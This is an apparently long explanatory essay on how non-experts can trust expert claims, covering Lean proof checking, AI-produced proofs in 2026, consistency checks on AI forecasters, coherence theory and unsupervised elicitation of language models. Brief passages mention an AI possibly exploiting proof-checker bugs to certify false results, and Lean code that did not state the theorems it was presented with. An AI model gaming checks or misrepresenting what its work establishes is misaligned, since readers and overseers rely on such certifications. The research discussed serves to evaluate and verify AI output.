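Few people can tell, just by thinking about it, whether the prime numbers ever run out. An argument that goes back to Euclid settles the question in four steps:

1. Take any whole number *n*, multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and add 1.
2. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1.
3. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the result has one, and by step 2 that factor is larger than *n*.
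4. So there is always a larger prime, and the primes never run out.

A novice can check a proof that he could never have found, so he escapes Cholbi's dilemma. P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if the answer were yes, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Most specialists think the answer is no.

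Long proofs are harder to trust. Suppose each step has one chance in a thousand of containing a mistake that every reader misses. A proof with 100 steps then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such mistakes, one with 1,000 steps has about a 37 percent chance, and one with 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000. Mathematicians can often repair a mistake, but only once they find it.

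### What a proof checker does

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct. Hales then organized a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

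Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if *a* and *b* are integers (ℤ) and both are even, then *a* + *b* is even. In Lean's library, "even" means equal to some integer added to itself, so the two `obtain` lines pick an *m* with *a* = *m* + *m* and an *n* with *b* = *n* + *n*. The last line uses *m* + *n* as the integer that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself, and a routine called `omega` does the arithmetic.

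Lean's kernel, the part of the program that makes the final check, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the assumptions, the definitions and earlier steps. If the author had offered *m* + *n* + 1, the arithmetic would have failed and Lean would have reported an error. The kernel applies the same rules whether the steps come from Hales, an undergraduate or an AI model, so nobody needs to judge the author's ability. Anyone relying on the theorem has to understand the statement and its definitions, but can ignore the rest.

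### When only insiders can follow the steps

Before proof checkers, mathematicians depended on readers to find errors in a proof. Between about 1885 and 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and other Italian geometers classified algebraic surfaces, the shapes that polynomial equations define. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and a reader who got stuck could not easily tell whether he lacked the intuition or the proof was missing a step. Early in the twentieth century, Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about these surfaces. Severi later announced that the proof was faulty, and Enriques spent much of the rest of his life trying to repair it. The theorem was true, and Henri Poincaré had proved it by other methods in 1910.

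Other claims were false. In 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where it pinches like two cones meeting at their tips. Fifty years later Wolf Barth wrote down an equation for a surface with 65, and anyone who knows enough algebra can check it. By then mathematicians had rebuilt the subject. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, tried to set out the school's proofs in a 1935 book, became dissatisfied with them, and turned to algebra for firmer foundations. Much of the Italians' classification survived. Their intuition had been good, but nobody could tell which results to keep until others supplied the missing steps.

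A more recent dispute is over the *abc* conjecture, which concerns positive whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the product is only 30. The conjecture is that only finitely many exceptions remain if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

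In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They used a theory of his own that few people could read. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in 2018 discussing the papers with him, and concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that could not be repaired. Mochizuki replied that they had treated distinct objects in his theory as identical. His institute's journal, of which he was chief editor, published the papers in 2021, after other editors had handled them. Some mathematicians around him regarded the conjecture as proved, but most specialists elsewhere did not. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona then offered his own way of completing the argument, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected.

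An outsider here could only count experts and ask who had taught them. In 2025 Mochizuki recommended formalizing his theory in Lean to free mathematical truth from social and political pressures. A finished Lean proof would settle the conjecture even for people who find the theory incomprehensible, because the conjecture is stated using only addition, multiplication and primes. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the people doing it had misunderstood him. The labour is no longer a great obstacle, since by Hales's account Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But somebody would still have to write an argument for Corollary 3.12 that passes Lean's checks.

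Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), writes that Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he wanted to convince himself that it was correct.

### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

In late October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that the *exponential-time hypothesis* is false. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which the solver marks each of *n* statements true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists had based many other results on this hypothesis. The proof gives a faster method. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but it was safe to assume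 the hypothesis was false.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. For a grid of four numbers with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids have longer formulas, with more than two billion billion terms for a 20-by-20 grid. There is a well-known shortcut for the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there is none for the permanent, and the new proofs confirm it. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid by addition and multiplication takes at least

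2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n* and some constant *k* > 0, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The proofs appeared less than four hours apart, with 73,000 and 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he understood little of the methods so far, but that the Lean versions certified the results well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

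Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. When a ball spins in ordinary space, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, also keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude, Anthropic's model, constructed one that does not. In 2023, the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper arguing that no such transformation exists. Enflo had constructed a famous counterexample for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, so a novice who went by credentials would have had good reason to believe him.

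The novice now has better evidence. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes running the Lean proof through three checkers written in different programming languages, all of which accepted it. By Goldman's test, their agreement is some evidence for the proof, because a bug in one program is unlikely to be in the others, although all three implement the same logic. People can also read the proof, which is only five pages long. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, went through it on video for more than an hour and accepted it, though he remains wary of checking by computer.

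Nobody has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released it on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of Lean he had written with Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said nobody understood the proof but he had never been more confident in one.

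Sutherland is an expert, but he was in a novice's position, accepting an answer from a source that had surpassed him. He did not have to rely on Claude's track record or reputation, because the programs he trusted check proofs without using any knowledge of number theory. Few people can repeat his checks at home. Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and managed it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Most people therefore rely on someone else's report that the checkers accepted a proof, but anybody with a large enough computer can expose a false report.

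Proof checkers can have bugs. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean made it possible to prove that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to prove something false. When he wrote, several AI results had needed retracting, but none of them had a Lean certificate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and withdrew three of them within a day. None of the three had been checked in Lean.

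Proofs also give mathematicians feedback on their hunches. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows roughly like *n* raised to some power. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that this power was 2, but in November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson lowered his own confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. Moral philosophers who are confident that eating meat is wrong have never had a comparable reason to adjust their confidence.

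### Statements and axioms

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3 is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement, and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

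A specialist spots this slip at once, but some statements take far more reading to check. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. Buzzard looked at the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a novice who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

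The Riemann hypothesis was safer, because Lean's library already contained a reviewed definition of it before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which turned it into a claim they could prove false. The proof no longer worked, as should happen when the statement is false.

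Proofs also depend on axioms, and no proof can show which ones to start from. In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the *continuum hypothesis*, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither disprove nor prove it. To settle the hypothesis, mathematicians would need a new axiom and some reason to adopt that axiom.

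Gödel suggested judging axioms partly by how fruitful they are. Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, argued around 2000 for axioms that make the continuum hypothesis false, and later favoured one that makes it true. Joel David Hamkins thinks there are many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. A novice can't check these views against anything outside the field, any more than they can check Singer's and Korsgaard's.

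The dispute has little effect on the rest of mathematics, because most theorems do not depend on the continuum hypothesis and mathematicians can say which assumptions the others need. Lean can list every axiom behind a proof, and the invariant subspace proof uses only the three standard ones. Even someone who rejects one of these axioms can agree that the theorem follows from all three.

### Which theorems matter

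Mathematicians disagree much more about importance. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is proved, and invited anyone who disagreed to comment. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Days before OpenAI announced a solution, Tao (2026) argued that the answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and feared that a solution produced mainly by AI would spoil it for that purpose.

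Disagreements like this come partly from different ideas of what mathematics is for. Hales values its consistency and its reliability in supporting science, and by that standard a proof nobody has read can be a complete success. Tao (2026) announced three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and ranked them by how well people had "digested" them, putting the Riemann hypothesis last. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the proof of the Riemann hypothesis themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

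They also disagree about what to do next. In September, Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization in principle but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

The number of later results that depend on a mathematical statement is a partly circular measure of its importance. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, partly because they already thought it important. Competition rankings have a similar problem, since a high ranking helps make the career that seems to confirm it. An outsider can have a proof checked by machine, but to learn whether the theorem was worth proving, he has to ask people whose judgment he cannot test.

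### What ethics and strategy would have to formalize

Moral philosophers can already prove some things. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both have rational preferences about gambles, and society's preferences respect those that everyone shares, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that "utility" in the theorem is a number representing a person's choices between gambles, and need not measure how well off the person is. The proof checker Lean could confirm Harsanyi's proof, but that would not answer Sen's objection, which is to how Harsanyi interpreted the theorem.

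Ethics also lacks agreed axioms. Philosophers can work out, as set theorists do, what follows from an assumption, such as that only welfare matters, and a novice could have a machine check that reasoning. But while a set theorist can leave the continuum hypothesis undecided for a whole career, someone deciding whether to end a pregnancy needs to know whether the assumption about welfare is true.

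Exact definitions would be even harder to supply. Even in computer science, Fortnow found it very complicated to fully formalize a statement he considered painfully obvious, that a computer can quickly carry out a certain series of simple operations (Computational Complexity, *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). Rival schools do not agree on definitions of words such as "harm", "consent" and "coercion", and applying these words to a real case takes the judgment that the novice lacks.

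A strategist might prove that two rational nuclear powers with certain weapons will never attack each other, but no proof can show that real leaders resemble the ones in her model. She also needs evidence about how leaders behave. Where such evidence is scarce, much of the work is conceptual research, whose results are hard to evaluate by experiment or formal proof.

The experts in either field could give a novice what Lean gives mathematicians only if they wrote down their premises, defined their terms, and stated rules for deciding which real cases the terms cover. Suppose a family and a hospital's ethics consultant did this for their disagreement about switching off a patient's ventilator. Both accept that it is wrong to kill a patient. The family adds a rule that switching off the ventilator counts as killing, and the consultant adds a rule that it counts as letting the patient die. Lean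 would confirm that each side's conclusion follows from its own premises.

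## What consistency tests show when the right answer is unknown

A proof checker cannot choose between the family and the consultant, because each side reasons correctly from its own premises. Suppose, though, that the consultant recommends switching off one patient's ventilator on Monday and leaving another's on on Tuesday, when the two cases differ only in the patients' names. If names make no difference to what is right, at least one of her recommendations was wrong, and a novice with no opinion about ventilators can see that. A *consistency check* like this one tests whether several answers can all be right, and it doesn't require knowing which are. Cholbi allows a novice to distrust an adviser who contradicts herself. It is less clear whether a novice should trust an adviser who never does. Most of the evidence comes from AI forecasts, because researchers can eventually compare a forecaster's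 consistency with its accuracy.

### Finding a mistake without the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Suppose nobody knows the right answers to the questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. A check consists of a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, chosen so that whenever *P* holds, the right answers must stand in relation *Q*. A judge who gives the answer *f*(*x*) to question *x* is consistent if, for all such questions,

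*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

A football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so its probability of winning cannot be higher than its probability of surviving. If a forecaster gives 50 percent for winning and 40 percent for surviving, at least one forecast is wrong, but the check does not show which.

For yes-or-no questions, contradictions also limit how accurate an adviser can be. An adviser who contradicts herself on 30 of 100 separate pairs of questions has given at least 30 wrong answers out of 200, so she is right at most 85 percent of the time. An adviser who never contradicts herself could be right about everything, or wrong about everything like the perfectly consistent violin judge.

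Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess because the best programs play far better than people. No human can reliably check such a program's rating of a single position, although anyone can see who wins a game. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns on the board and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings before and after rotating or reflecting the board. The ratings differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1 percent of the positions, by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions.

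In another test, the researchers played the move Leela recommended, which should leave its rating of the game almost unchanged. In one position from a master-level game, playing the recommended move cut Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68 percent to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a discrepancy counted as a failure.

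These results from 2023 show that an amateur can catch a world-beating program's mistake. They also show that equally good players can differ in consistency, so choosing the more consistent one does not always get you a stronger player. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another program, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. When they played each version's recommended moves, the rating shifted by more than 0.25 in 5.1 percent of positions for the version with a neural network, but in only 1.6 percent for the version with handwritten rules.

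### Betting against a forecaster's contradictions

Forecasters can contradict themselves in many ways, and it is hard to say whether one contradiction is worse than another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured them all in money. They treat each probability as a price that a trader can change. If the trader changes the probability of what actually happens from *p* to *q*, he earns log *q* − log *p* dollars, using natural logarithms. The size of a contradiction is the largest profit he can guarantee whatever happens. If a forecaster gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, this profit is

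*V* = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Suppose she gives 60 percent to both. Each square root is then about 0.49, and *V* is about 0.04. The trader earns this amount by moving both probabilities to 50 percent. Whatever happens, he loses log(0.6/0.5), or about 18 cents, on one question and gains log(0.5/0.4), or about 22 cents, on the other. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, roughly what 50 and 60 percent would produce, so she fails clearly. The measure is stricter near certainty. The total of 89 percent and 1 percent is also ten points from 100, but the violation is nearly six times as large as for 50 and 60.

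They applied ten checks of this kind to language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because all the questions had since been settled, they could compare each model's violations with its *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent models were also more accurate.

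| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the first check had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. On the news questions, models that did better on the check of opposites tended to be less accurate. Still, the ten checks together predicted accuracy slightly better than the models' error rates on a standard knowledge exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

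Some checks may be less informative because they are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who says 50 percent to every question passes the tests that compare a question with its opposite or with a reworded version. She fails the first check in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a forecaster could pass all ten checks without knowing anything. If she invented a detailed history of the next decade and answered every question from it, she would never contradict herself, but most of her confident predictions would be wrong.

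Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. They asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers as the imaginary trader would. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

### Cause or symptom

The 60 percent example helps explain this disappointing result. Before the correction, the squared errors on the two questions are 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. After both forecasts move to 50 percent, each error is 0.25, so the average improves by only 0.01, whether or not the event happens. On the original question alone, the correction helps if the event does not happen and hurts if it does. The correction removes the contradiction without using any information about which forecast was wrong.

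Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to supply that information from the forecaster's reasoning. They had GPT-5.1 search the news and answer 1,587 test questions, along with related questions written by another model, such as whether each event would not happen. A smaller model then read the forecasts and the reasons for them and produced new forecasts. The researchers had trained it on earlier questions to be accurate, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts. The new forecasts improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced different kinds of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent.

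They also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with parts removed. The last column of the table covers probabilities that should add up to 100 percent.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
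| No access to the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest changes that remove every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Both methods in the last two rows achieved perfect consistency, but one improved the forecasts slightly and the other made them worse. When the smaller model could not read the reasons, it removed nearly as many contradictions as before but lost most of its gain in accuracy. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model forecast about as well as the full method and still removed half of the inconsistency.

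In these experiments, consistency seems to be more a result of accuracy than a cause of it. A forecaster who understands an election better will give more accurate probabilities, which will also be more consistent, but forcing her probabilities to be consistent does not improve her understanding. A contradiction might still help by prompting her to recheck the evidence, and Yuan and colleagues designed their method partly with this in mind. But the version given only repeated forecasts of the same question was about as accurate, so comparing related questions seems to have contributed little.

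The accuracy also came from an outside source, because Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on questions whose outcomes they knew. It could therefore learn which kinds of reasoning had led to good forecasts. Nobody has a comparable set of settled questions about euthanasia.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have long argued about whether *coherence*, the degree to which a set of judgments agree and support one another, makes those judgments likely to be true. In 1946 C. I. Lewis considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence, but together they can make the story very probable, because witnesses giving false reports could have told many different stories.

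Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, who are equally likely to be guilty at first. Suppose each witness names the real criminal 28 percent of the time and each innocent suspect 8 percent of the time, so a single witness is usually wrong. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises only from 10 to 28 percent. But it reaches 58 percent if two independent witnesses name him, 83 percent if three do, and 94 percent if four do.

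Lewis thought this worked only if each report had some credibility of its own. In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued instead that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserves any belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a proof that Lewis was right, under the usual definition of independence. A witness is as likely to make a worthless report when it is false as when it is true. Four witnesses who pick names at random will all name Smith once in 10,000 times whether or not he did it, so their agreement leaves the probability of his guilt at 10 percent. The witnesses must also be independent, as in Goldman's test of agreement.

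### When the more coherent story is less likely to be true

Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, more coherence does not always mean a higher probability of truth. Erik Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia article, proved one such theorem in 2005. In the example with ten suspects, five of whom are women, two witnesses might both name Smith, or both might say only that the criminal is a woman. The agreement about Smith is more striking, and one popular measure of coherence gives it a score of 10, compared with 2 for the agreement that the criminal is a woman.

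Suppose each witness either saw the crime and tells the truth, or saw nothing and guesses. If each has an even chance of having seen it, the more striking agreement is more likely to be true, with a probability of 93 percent compared with 90. If the chance is only one in ten, it is less likely to be true, at 33 percent compared with 60. The right ranking therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are, which can't be determined from the content of their stories. Olsson showed that every measure based only on that content has the same problem unless it gives all such agreements the same score.

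One might object that Smith's guilt was less probable than a woman's guilt to begin with. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, avoid this objection by comparing two sets of three claims that start out equally likely to be entirely true. A different source reports each claim. A source with a reliability of 0.9 is one-tenth as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true, and a source with a reliability of 0.5 is half as likely.

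| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false, before any reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports from sources with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports from sources with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Whichever of two sets of claims a measure ranks as more coherent, that set will be less probable than the other at some level of the sources' reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption behind this result is that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. They also show that the problem disappears when the sets are pairs of claims and both pairs are equally likely to be jointly true at the start.

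Critics have questioned what else the theorems should hold fixed, and some reject using probability to measure coherence. Staffan Angere accepted the theorems but found in computer simulations that, by almost all established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. Paleka and colleagues similarly found that consistency in forecasts was a useful clue on average but no guarantee. However, Angere's simulations assumed the kind of sources that a novice in ethics is trying to find.

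Coherence can also be evidence about the witnesses. At least in simple cases, people who agree in detail are more likely to have seen something than to be guessing, although a theorem shows that this inference is not reliable in general. Detailed agreement among moral advisers may not help a novice recognize experts, since the advisers may agree only because they had the same teachers.

### Whether the correlation carries over to ethics

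Paleka and colleagues proposed consistency as a substitute for accuracy on questions that will take years to settle. The case is weaker for moral questions, which may never be settled. They excluded every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent, so they found the correlation between consistency and accuracy among forecasters they already knew to have some skill. Lewis's argument similarly requires witnesses with some credibility. A novice cannot first exclude the moral advisers who do worse than guessing.

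The novice also could not tell which checks to use. Paleka and colleagues had to compare the checks with outcomes to learn that the one on conditional probabilities was informative and the one on opposites was not always informative. The correlation for opposites was positive on one set of ordinary forecasting questions and negative on another, so it would be rash to assume that any check stays informative in ethics.

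John Rawls recommended another way to become consistent in ethics, which is to adjust one's principles and judgments about cases until the two fit. Defenders of rival theories could all do this, just as Cholbi admits that they can all pass his tests. By Lewis's argument, this fit supports the result only if the original judgments were somewhat reliable, which is the point in dispute. One person's judgments are also not independent of each other, since the same upbringing shaped them.

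Pretenders can prepare for consistency checks too. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, its rate of serious contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its rate between answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. A novice should therefore choose the checks himself and keep them secret until the adviser has answered.

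In ethics, people may also disagree about the rules behind the checks, though some rules are widely acceptable. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but approved it after the record was made worse. People who disagree about when to grant bail can agree that this makes no sense. But a novice would have to take a side before using some other rules, such as the rule that killing one person to save five is equally right or wrong whether the killer diverts a boxcar or pushes someone into its path. A utilitarian will count different answers to the two cases as a contradiction, while someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will think that the right answers are different.

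Researchers could still test how far the correlation extends. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, so researchers will be able to see whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate about events several years away. A similar study could ask mathematicians how likely unproved statements are to be true, check their probabilities for contradictions, and wait for proofs. If the same checks predicted accuracy in weather, politics and mathematics, even for people trained in different schools, that would be some reason to expect them to work in ethics too. If each subject needed different checks, a novice would have no way to find the right ones for ethics.

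## Training AI models on coherence instead of correct labels

Yuan and colleagues made forecasts more accurate by training a model on questions whose outcomes they knew. A developer who wants a model to judge claims that no person can judge has no known answers to train it on, but the model may already contain them. A *pretrained* model has been trained only to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text includes conspiracy theories as well as textbooks, so the model may repeat a popular mistake even if its internal workings distinguish the mistake from the truth. *Unsupervised elicitation* is the attempt to draw out the knowledge in a model without anyone marking its answers right or wrong, usually by rewarding answers that fit together.

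### Looking for truth inside the model

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They took a claim, added "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and recorded the numbers for both. Then they searched for a way to combine the numbers into a score that was clearly high for one copy and clearly low for the other. A measure of truth would have this property, because a claim and its denial can't both be true.

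Things other than truth can also pass a consistency test. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search could instead find whether a claim agreed with a character in the prompt. Someone who accepts a claim rejects its denial, so the character's opinions pass the test as easily as the truth does. The method also didn't show which end of the score meant "true". Like the consistent violin judge, it could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and researchers reported whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

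### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added the stronger requirement that each answer be predictable from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims and searches for the best way to label each one true or false. The score for a complete set of labels, *D*, has two parts.

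The first part is *mutual predictability*. The program hides one label, shows the pretrained model every other claim with its label, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each claim and adds up the logarithms:

*P*(*D*) = Σ log *p*(label *i* | claim *i* and all the other labelled claims).

The second part, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled true. The combined score is

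*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *α* sets the balance between the parts and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on a software test with writing correct code, again in both directions. The table shows scores for three ways of labelling the claims, based on invented probabilities.

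| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × *P* | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first two labellings are equally consistent, and only mutual predictability separates them. The third is absurd but scores best, because a label is easy to predict when every label is the same, and the penalty is too small to make up for it. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly:

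1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the best-scoring pair. A new label can overturn an old one in this way.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by an amount *d*, keep it with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
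5. Return to step 2.

The fourth step lets the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being kept at first, but only about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth iteration. Once the claims are labeled, the researchers train the model on them or put them in its prompt as examples.

### Matching correct labels

The table compares the accuracy of Burns's probe, of models using ICM's labels, and of models using labels from a benchmark or from people.

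| Task | Burns's probe | ICM's labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

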